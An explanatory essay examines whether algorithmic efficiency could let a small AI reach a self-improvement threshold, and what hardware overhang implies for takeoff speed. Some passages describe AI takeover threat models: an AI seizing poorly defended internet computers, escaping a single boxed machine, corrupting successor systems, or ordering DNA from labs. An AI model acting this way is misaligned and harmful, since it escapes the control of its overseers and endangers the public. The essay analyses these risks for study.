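# Could a small AI be as dangerous as a large one? Algorithms, computing power and the speed of takeoff

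## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each AI system builds a better successor and capability rises far and fast. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left implicit the need for the design process to repeat, with a first AI creating a second and the second a third.

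More recent writers tend to define the intelligence explosion by its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea is much less marginal than it was in Good's time.

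Such a process might not need an enormous machine. Suppose it starts once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence. A well-designed program might reach that level on a modest computer, while a badly designed one would need a warehouse full of chips, and the two would be equally dangerous. If this argument is sound, the size of a machine is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing some or all of the work of making better AI. Ord uses the term for cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where improvement soon tapers off. An intelligence explosion is therefore only one possible result of recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years.

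The "self" in "self-improvement" is used loosely. The term covers a model that helps write the training code for its successor, even though its own files don't change. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the word "self" for this reason. He notes that today's AI agents are many instances of one trained model, and that their strongest gains have come on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer automatically. He doubts that these gains carry over to everything else that improving an AI requires.

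### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that a system uses. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the calculation that developers use to produce a model. Running compute is the calculation that the finished model uses each time someone runs it. The two can differ enormously. A company might train a model on 10,000 chips for three months and then run a copy of it on ten. Anyone who obtained the finished model would need only ten chips to use it, not the 10,000 needed to train it.

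Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how much capability a method gets from each unit of compute. It is measured by comparing methods. If a new method matches an old one's results with a tenth of the calculation, its A is ten times higher. Effective compute is A × C, where C is the physical compute. A new program with an A of 1,000 therefore has the same effective compute as an old program with an A of 1 running on 1,000 times as much physical compute.

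| Program and machine | A | C (chips) | A × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program on 1,000 chips | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New program on 1 chip | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| New program on 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The hardware shrinks a thousandfold between the top row and the middle row, but effective compute stays the same. This calculation is correct only if the new method has a 1,000-fold advantage on a single chip. Some methods might have that advantage only on big machines, in which case the figure in the middle row would be too high.

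Ord describes economic models in which the same product measures the total labour an AI supplies, L = CA. In the model he discusses, AI already does research as well as a person, so doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research the same chips produce. He warns that this kind of growth is an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", because it adds workers without making them cleverer. Using A × C to measure a system's intelligence also assumes that the system can use spare computation to think better as well as to do more thinking.

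### The argument in four premises

Call the threshold T: the level of effective compute at which an AI can drive its own improvement. The argument then runs like this.

1. Self-improvement takes off once an AI reaches some level of intelligence, T.
2. That level is the same whatever machine the AI runs on.
3. Better algorithms can replace compute, without limit in the range that matters.
4. What makes an AI dangerous is reaching T.

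Conclusion: a small AI at T is as dangerous as a large one at T.

The argument has no standard version. Its parts come from different writers, and some of those writers hold other views that are hard to reconcile with the argument as a whole.

The idea of a take-off level (premise 1) goes back to Good, who set it very high, at a machine that beats everyone at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this level is sufficient but far higher than necessary, since an AI need only be good at building AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he illustrates the idea of a level with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows unaided if k is above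 1. Likewise, an AI's improvements might lead to enough further improvement to keep the process going, or to too little. Yudkowsky says expressly that the comparison is not evidence. He calls the level a matter of great uncertainty, but guesses that it falls between a program that only tidies up other programs' code and a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann with many hands.

Chan and colleagues also describe a threshold that they judge AI has not yet reached, but theirs measures the productivity gains that AI brings to research. A whole company achieves those gains with its staff, chips and experiments, and it is not obvious that they translate into a level of intelligence that one program could have on its own.

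Premise 2, that the level is the same on every machine, needs a common scale for comparing very different systems. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly assumes, as a simplification, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. He also stipulates that intelligence depends only on a system's behaviour, meaning its outputs. If so, two systems with the same outputs are equally intelligent regardless of how much hardware each uses, which is roughly what premise 2 requires. A reader who thinks intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, so that one system can be better at some and worse at others, has reason to reject premise 2.

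The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that better algorithms can replace compute. People who worried early about AI often leaned towards this view. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and that Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of chips, would not solve it. Chalmers likewise thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. These views support premise 3 less than they seem to. If software is the bottleneck, more hardware will not produce AI by itself, but it does not follow that further insight can keep reducing the hardware needed.

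Yudkowsky argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power is needed to create such an AI "as a function of any particular level of knowledge about cognition". He says "we know almost nothing" about this function. He is confident only that, with enough knowledge, one could build a mind as capable as a human one using fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs.

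One point near the ignorant end of the curve has a rough value. Natural selection produced human intelligence through random mutation, recombination and survival, without foresight or understanding. Yudkowsky cites a naive estimate that it searched through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms, and adds that the true figure could be far higher. (This measures the search for a design, so it resembles training compute more than running compute.) Human engineers, with foresight, have beaten evolution at particular tasks in a tiny fraction of the time, for example by building wheeled vehicles that outrun cheetahs. So knowledge can replace a great deal of search. Premise 3 goes further, because it requires that knowledge keep reducing the computation needed until it fits on whatever machine one means by "small".

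Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote that if algorithmic advantages are large compared with hardware advantages, anyone who wants well-intentioned projects to come first should care most about which projects have the smartest researchers. If hardware advantages are large compared with the differences between researchers, access to computing resources matters more.

Premise 4, that the danger lies in reaching T, is about what happens after T is reached. Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, without mentioning the size of the machine on which it began. It would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. A single misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would take away society's chance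 to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems, and a developer a few months ahead could turn that lead into a decisive one.

Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden explosion seems at first to support the same conclusion. In it, the first AI to get sustained returns from improving itself does so by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware, so an AI that started small could grow. But in that case hardware is worth stealing, so it adds something to the danger. Yudkowsky also holds that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, so premise 4 makes sense only as a comparison between systems with similar goals.

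### Two readings of a fixed level

A natural shorthand for premises 1 and 2 is that self-improvement begins at "a fixed level of algorithmic intelligence". This phrase is ambiguous, and how a reader interprets it can make the argument look better or worse than it is.

On the total-capability reading, A × C, the combined result of program and machine, is fixed. The small AI makes up for having less hardware with a better algorithm. In the table, the old program on 1,000 chips and the new program on one chip both have an effective compute of 1,000. If T is 1,000, both have reached it. The conclusion then follows almost from the definitions alone, provided that the new program is possible, which premise 3 has to guarantee.

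On the same-algorithm reading, only A is fixed. Two people run the same new program, one on a single chip and the other on 1,000 chips, so the second has a thousand times the effective compute. A shared algorithm therefore does not imply that the two machines are equally dangerous.

Good's own writing mixes the two. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought "is handicapped by having a small brain". After that, engineers could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. This is an argument for scaling up while keeping the basic mechanism roughly the same. Good then imagined teaching the machine how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine",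 which raises both A and C. He even suggested that a machine might improve itself by becoming larger. In the abstract of his *Speculations* (1965), he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". So although the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, he did not argue for the small AI.

Yudkowsky's language fits the total-capability reading better. He describes past attempts at producing intelligence as combinations of "algorithm intelligence + amount of search", and expects that some new combination will eventually set off an explosion. That combination could be a weak algorithm with a vast search or a strong algorithm with a modest one.

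Even on the total-capability reading, the conclusion is only that a small AI can match a large AI with a worse program. This doesn't extend to a large AI with the same program, and owners of large machines can adopt good programs too. When they do, they have more compute than the newly invented AI needs, a surplus that people in the field call a hardware overhang.

### What "small" and "dangerous" can mean

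"Small" can refer to the length of an AI's code, but a short program can need almost any amount of hardware. Evolution follows a very short recipe of mutation, recombination and selection, yet carrying it out took a vast number of organisms. "Small" can also refer to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a trained model. A model with few parameters needs little memory, but a user can still spend a lot on computing by having it work on one problem for days or by running thousands of copies. The argument depends on a third sense, that the AI needs little hardware, and here the difference between training and running matters again. If an AI runs on one chip after a gigantic training run, a thief needs little hardware to use it, although its maker needed a great deal to train it.

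"Dangerous" also covers several cases. An AI could be dangerous because it thinks better than people do, because it thinks faster, because there are very many copies of it, or because it can improve itself. Chalmers distinguishes the quality of thought from its speed, and credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an argument for an explosion in speed alone. Suppose AIs take over designing computers, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. On paper, speed doubles infinitely many times within four years without the AIs becoming any cleverer, though physical limits would stop the process at some point.

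The number of copies of an AI that can run at once can matter as much as their speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. A person running the same software on one chip would have a proportionally smaller workforce, perhaps a single AI researcher.

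This is a problem for the simple form of premise 4. The conclusion is most plausible for quality of thought, because if a good enough program can run on one chip, each copy reasons as well there as it would in a warehouse full of them. Speed and the number of copies depend directly on C. A system's ability to improve itself may also depend on speed and numbers, not only on whether it understands AI research. Chan and colleagues observe that progress in AI would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. If the same is true of artificial researchers, a lone copy on a small machine could be fully able to improve itself but do so far more slowly than a million copies of the same program.

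## Is there one fixed level at which self-improvement takes off?

Good said that a machine cleverer than its designers would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers broke this claim into steps so that a doubter could say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

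Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Like Yudkowsky, he also argues that engineers should reach human intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight. For the step to AI+, he relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation may not be either, because simulating an ordinary brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always leave room for improvement.

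The explosion comes with the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by a ratio δ, and every later system can design a successor that is ahead of it by at least the same ratio. If δ is 1.1, a 10% gain each time, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, the total improvement is only about 21%, even after infinitely many generations.

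He thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is thin support, because we can't infer what happens over 49 generations of machines from a comparison between two people at one moment in history.

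Chalmers's argument also implies that if people can build AI+, humanity is already at the take-off point, and the first AI+ continues a process that people began. He adds that the process could in principle start far below the human level, with a system that is poor at most things but able to improve itself, though he knows of no clear example. Take-off therefore depends on the ability to build better AI, which may not go with general intelligence.

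Chalmers makes this explicit in a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires only some ability, G, that a system can use to build systems with more of it. Programming ability is one candidate. This version helps defend premise 1 against the objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend. Other abilities that people worry about, such as waging war or taking over the world, will grow along with G only if they correlate with it. Chalmers suspects that enough of them do, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

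### Critical points

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate what crossing a threshold could look like. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that the Chicago reactor would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team built the 57th layer with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then pulled one rod out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and settled. After the last pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. During that rise k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, was 1.0006.

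The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the further decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a sharp threshold doesn't guarantee a fast process. Its speed depends on how far the system is past the threshold and how long each round takes.

The reactor also shows why it matters which quantity the threshold refers to. Adding more of much the same uranium bricks raised k, because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before escaping. Nuclear weapons raise k by compressing the material. A critical point can therefore depend on both the amount of material and its arrangement. Similarly, T, defined as a level of effective compute, depends on both hardware and algorithm, though nobody has measured k for an AI.

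Yudkowsky argued for such a point at greater length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects his 2008 exchange of blog posts and later in-person debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He argued that when a system's output becomes the thing that improves the system, progress should either slow to a halt or accelerate rapidly. Steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He gave two examples of progress halting. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself once for a gain of perhaps 50%, after which it can't improve itself further. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, used them to make a few more improvements, and then stalled.

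Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. One was that an AI reaches a point in its development after which it can improve itself strongly and sustainably. Another was that a well-designed mind should need far fewer computing operations than a human one. Elsewhere he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's, though he said he had "no real numbers behind it". Together, these views come close to the argument for the small AI.

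But one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how much hardware can matter. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast at finding improvements, each improvement now benefits far more hardware, and the process might become self-sustaining. The algorithm is the same before and after the takeover, so if he is right about this case, any take-off level depends on the program and the hardware together.

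### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if self-improving tools could take off anywhere, they should have done so there. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools require more than a few key ideas. They also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

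He doubted that any single feature makes a mind good, just as no single feature makes New York a good city. He expected improvements to come from many teams and leak from each to the others, so no project would pull far ahead. He also estimated that a single AI's capacity would have to double about sixty times for it to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that people would do much of the early work, over some years. He thought the AI would then need a further hundredfold to millionfold improvement to reach advanced nanotechnology, which would carry it the rest of the way.

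Yudkowsky's better answer was that Engelbart's tools made his staff more productive but didn't change their brains. An AI that redesigns its own thinking improves the mind that makes the improvements, which no human institution has ever done. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but differ greatly in ability, which hints that a few last changes to a mind can produce a huge jump. He called this only a light suggestion.

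Hanson attributed the same gap to culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned, and culture "has a threshold effect", bringing little benefit until it has enough support. Similarly, he thought people had probably tried science many times before enough of them were in close enough contact to keep it going. So Hanson accepts that thresholds exist, but he sees them as properties of a community. If he's right, a brilliant program alone on a small machine might be as limited as a brilliant human was before language.

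The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave another answer to the comparison with chimpanzees in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology, so these abilities could stay undeveloped and then improve quickly once they began to matter. AI developers, however, pursue useful abilities from the start. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, and before that, one slightly worse still. Those earlier systems would already have changed the economy and sped up research.

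This is a stronger argument against a single dramatic day than against a threshold. Fermi's team raised k gradually, and the reactor still behaved differently once k passed 1. Christiano's point has more force against premise 4. When the first small AI reaches T, people will already be using many systems that are nearly as good, so it will have much less of an advantage over everyone else than in Yudkowsky's story.

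Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw language models very well. Yudkowsky thought programmers with only partial understanding were unlikely to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to redesign itself. He said that if they did, it would count against him to some degree, and the path so far looks more like that than like his main scenario. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge. But he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and developers have come much further in roughly that way than he expected. His picture of many teams sharing the gains also looks doubtful. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, sees two or three companies consolidating their control of the best models.

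### Diminishing returns

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is already improving AI research. He argues that for this to become a runaway process, models must keep producing better models, each model must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

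Lambert's first source of friction is that the kind of research AI can automate is too narrow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has released a tool, autoresearch, that lets AI agents run experiments to lower a model's error on test data. This works when there is one number to improve. But a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of refining a trained model is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

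He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the claim that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with a separate study, which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a weak measure of progress, since one patent can be worth more than ten thousand others.

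Lambert's third condition seems stronger than it needs to be. A chain reaction can lose most of its neutrons and still grow, as long as each neutron leads on average to more than one other. Similarly, AI research could waste a lot of effort and still accelerate. His evidence would count against a threshold if the losses grew faster than the gains, and he does expect more loss and repetition as companies put more agents on a problem. But he is describing what models can do now, and a better model might also have more of the judgement he finds missing.

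The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to keep improving at an accelerating rate over a very wide range, and he argues that its defenders have given little evidence for this extraordinary claim. He gives several reasons to expect otherwise: good ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

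A defender can make two replies. Chalmers's argument works if the proportionality thesis holds for a limited number of generations in one class of systems, so it doesn't need unlimited growth. Yudkowsky thinks the chess record reflects a crude method. The chess computer Deep Blue searched through huge numbers of possible moves, so each further gain in strength took many times more computation. Its opponent, Garry Kasparov, relied on patterns that made most of that search unnecessary. A better method can therefore change how strongly returns diminish. Both replies show how an explosion could happen, but neither gives the evidence Thorstad asks for, and he seems right that the burden of proof is on those who predict one.

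### The objection from computational complexity

A more mathematical version of the worry comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For some problems it grows extremely fast. The travelling salesman problem, for instance, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and each added city multiplies the number of possible routes. If most of the problems an intelligent agent faces are like this, a much cleverer AI will solve only slightly bigger problems than a less clever one can.

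The writer Ramez Naam applies this to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it can do twice as much design work. That is enough to design a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, which is only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. With the available computation held fixed, each round brings a smaller gain and the process levels off.

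*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is the fullest reply. Gwern points out that Naam's AI could do better than 70% by copying itself. He also argues that complexity theory is mostly about exact solutions in the worst case, which agents rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Go is also a hard problem in the technical sense, yet machines can beat every human player. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same steep growth in difficulty even if one of them runs a thousand times faster.

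Gwern also argues that small advantages can compound. He compares the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. If we ignore draws, these ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Likewise, a small edge in each business or military decision can become a decisive advantage over a long series of them.

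This is a good answer to anyone who infers from complexity theory that AI can't be very dangerous, but it is a weaker defence of a take-off level. An agent can win nearly every match without being able to build a better agent, so compounding advantages support premise 4 more than premise 1. Gwern also relies on the fact that an AI can acquire more hardware. He treats fixed resources as a special case, relevant perhaps to an AI confined to one computer, and asks how intelligent such an AI could be if it can't get out. But that is the case that matters for a small AI. If it must escape to more hardware before it can improve much, reaching T on a small machine is not enough by itself.

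### Whether the level stays constant

If a threshold does exist, it is the point where an AI's improvements lead, on average, to at least as much further improvement. That point depends on the AI's abilities and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, which changes over time.

The threshold rises as researchers use up the easy improvements. An AI that could have kept a chain of discoveries going in a young field may be too weak to do so twenty years later. Starting later partly makes up for this, because the AI begins with the more efficient algorithms that people have already discovered.

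The threshold falls as tools, published research and human help accumulate. Today's AI systems work inside companies whose staff choose the goals, notice when a result is misleading and combine many small gains into a working model. With that help, a company and its AI together might reach self-sustaining improvement while the AI alone is still well short of it. A copy of that AI in somebody's basement would have to do the staff's work itself. It would still benefit from published research, and Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements.

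Yudkowsky thinks that different combinations of algorithm and search could set off an explosion, so his account suggests a boundary with many points on it. He calls it a frontier of "intelligence cross brute force". Researchers push this frontier outward all the time, whenever a program searches more possibilities than any equally clever program before it. None of these advances has set off an explosion yet, so he gives the next one much less than a 50% chance of doing so. He thinks it much more likely that one of them will over the coming decades.

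He adds that the level depends on how careful the developers are. A project that wants its AI to prove each change safe before making it would need an AI more skilled in computer science than a reckless project would. The careful project's AI would therefore start improving itself at a higher level of ability, even on the same hardware.

Premise 2 therefore needs qualifying. Two systems with equal effective compute are probably about equally close to taking off if they are built at the same time and have the same access to tools and people. But there is little reason to think that takeoff starts at the same level of effective compute for every project and in every year.

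### The level needed to do harm

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky also proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science": every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. The figures are a joke, but dangerous technologies do take less brilliance to use than to invent. In Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden explosion, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, a service nobody sold when Good was writing in 1965.

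The level needed for self-improvement can rise, fall or stay the same while the level needed to do harm drops steadily, because the two depend on past discoveries in different ways. Someone who wants to misuse a technology can use everything others have already invented, without inventing anything new. An AI that wants to improve itself can also use past inventions as tools, but it has to find the next improvement, and earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

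An AI can also pass either level without passing the other. Yudkowsky imagines one that is very good at computer science but poor at manipulating people. An AI that could help a terrorist make a pathogen might be unable to improve its own design. Premise 4 places the danger at T, which is too high for this kind of harm. A small AI that never takes off could still be clever enough to help someone kill a great many people, and it needs to be less clever as the tools get better.

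## What a fixed threshold implies for the speed of takeoff

Suppose self-improvement begins at a fixed level of effective compute, T, although it is doubtful that one level holds for every project in every year. The speed of takeoff would also depend on how much spare hardware exists when the first AI reaches T, and on how many of the easy improvements its makers have already made.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

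*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the part about hardware. ("Singularity" here means roughly the same as an intelligence explosion.) The paper starts from an argument made by several earlier writers, including Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They argued that chips keep getting cheaper, so within a few decades anyone will be able to buy more processing power than a human brain has. Programmers will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades of that, so it should exist before 2060.

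Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises the paper's finding that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had grown far less. Perhaps progress depends on a series of rare ideas and slow experiments that extra researchers can't speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve no more than a thousand working for ten.

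The main result doesn't depend on who is right about this. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. In 2010 that supply followed Moore's Law. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes fifteen years.

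If software is the limit, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time somebody finds them, the biggest machines are far larger than the program needs. Their owners can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version, so the takeoff can be sudden. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is late and gradual.

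He also thought the late scenario was more dangerous, because few people would be prepared for it after years of disappointing results. Developers would have little time to make the AI docile and a strong incentive to cut corners on safety in order to be first. Some people have inferred that developers should use up the spare hardware early. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects this policy as suicidal while nobody knows how to align such an AI.

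The small AI belongs in the late scenario, because if a program can reach T on one chip, anyone who owns a thousand chips can reach T and have 999 chips left over.

### What counts as an overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Without an overhang, the hardware is still expensive when the software is developed, so the first powerful AI systems are expensive to run and stay rare.

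Other people use the term differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that the writer's friends gave several definitions when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the writer considers useless as a concept. The post proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter objects that this has little to do with whether takeoff would be sudden, the question for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term. The AI Impacts definition is the relevant one for that question.

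An AI that needed every available chip during training can still arrive with a large overhang, because training a model can take far more computing power than running it. In the earlier example, the company trains a model on 10,000 chips and needs only ten to run it, so the same chips can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. This undermines the 2010 argument, in which Sandberg assumed that an AI which only just fits the largest available machine leaves no room for copies.

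*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, similarly concludes that shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, its owners will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's existing compute could run at least millions. So even an early takeoff, in which hardware is the limit, might not start gradually.

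This kind of overhang shrinks when each copy needs more compute to run. Developers have increasingly improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering, which takes more compute. If each copy in the example needs 1,000 chips instead of ten, the company can run only ten copies. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord therefore expects that a rapid increase in the compute used to run deployed models would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

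Longer reasoning may also have the benefit of spreading out the arrival of new dangers, as a contributor to *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argues. ("COT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) If developers can get a new ability from an existing model by paying for more reasoning, fewer new abilities arrive all at once with the next large model. Another contributor points out that extra running time can't always make up for a weaker mind, since someone who can't solve a problem in 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40.

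### AI that only just fits its hardware

Even if an AI already uses all of its machine's capacity, it could still rewrite its own software to use that capacity better. *AI boxing for hardware bound agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it couldn't do so quickly. The post contrasts two stories, which it calls "Foom" and "Moof". In "Foom", all that AI lacks is the right algorithm. A hacker working at home finds it, and ten minutes later his AI has conquered the world. In "Moof", AI lacks hardware and training. Google spends five years training an AI that is about as intelligent as a five-year-old child, and a few years later people have human-level assistants on their phones.

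The writer expects Moof because developers will have found the easy improvements before AI reaches human level. An AI as intelligent as a dog would already be valuable, since a company could train it once and copy the training to millions of others. Companies would spend billions making it efficient and would adopt any trick that made it even twice as powerful. The first human-level AI would have only the improvements that human researchers had missed left to find.

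The post also cites historical examples. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and people invented writing independently in at least three places, which suggests that breakthroughs depend on the right conditions rather than a lone genius. The writer would bet at least 20 to 1 against Foom, and suggests settling the bet by whether the hardware used to train the first human-level AI costs more or less than $1 million. A commenter who works on AI alignment offered the same odds, provided human-level AI arrives by 2050.

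Companies now train their leading models on hardware that costs far more than $1 million, so the writer would probably win. But this is a poor test of the small-AI argument, because a company could spend billions training a model that then runs on a cheap machine.

Other commenters attacked the argument itself. One noted that it requires AI to reach human level just as people run out of improvements they can find. This didn't happen in chess, where ordinary programmers went on improving the software after it had matched human players. The same commenter thought simultaneous discoveries could equally well show that everyone was waiting for the same idea, since even with fast computers the ancient Greeks would still have needed to invent probability.

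This commenter also estimated how fast such an AI might think. Suppose the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every eighteen months. Running a new machine for about two years then provides as much computation as someone could have got by running every earlier machine at that price since computers began. A developer who needs all the available compute therefore has little reason to train an AI for much longer than two years. If the AI needs 20 years of experience to reach adult level, the machine must run it at ten times human speed to finish in two. If the developer must also try 100 versions in those two years to find one that works, the machine needs 100 times as much computing power. If it then runs only the successful version, that AI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person.

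The post's writer replied that 20 years was too high, since children are intelligent at three and people spend much of their lives asleep or watching television. On this view, the first human-level AI would run at roughly human speed on a platform costing over $10 million, then get faster with Moore's Law over several years. But even three years of experience and 100 versions imply an AI 150 times as fast as a person. The calculation's assumptions are rough, but it's hard to see how a machine large enough to develop an AI could be only just large enough to run it.

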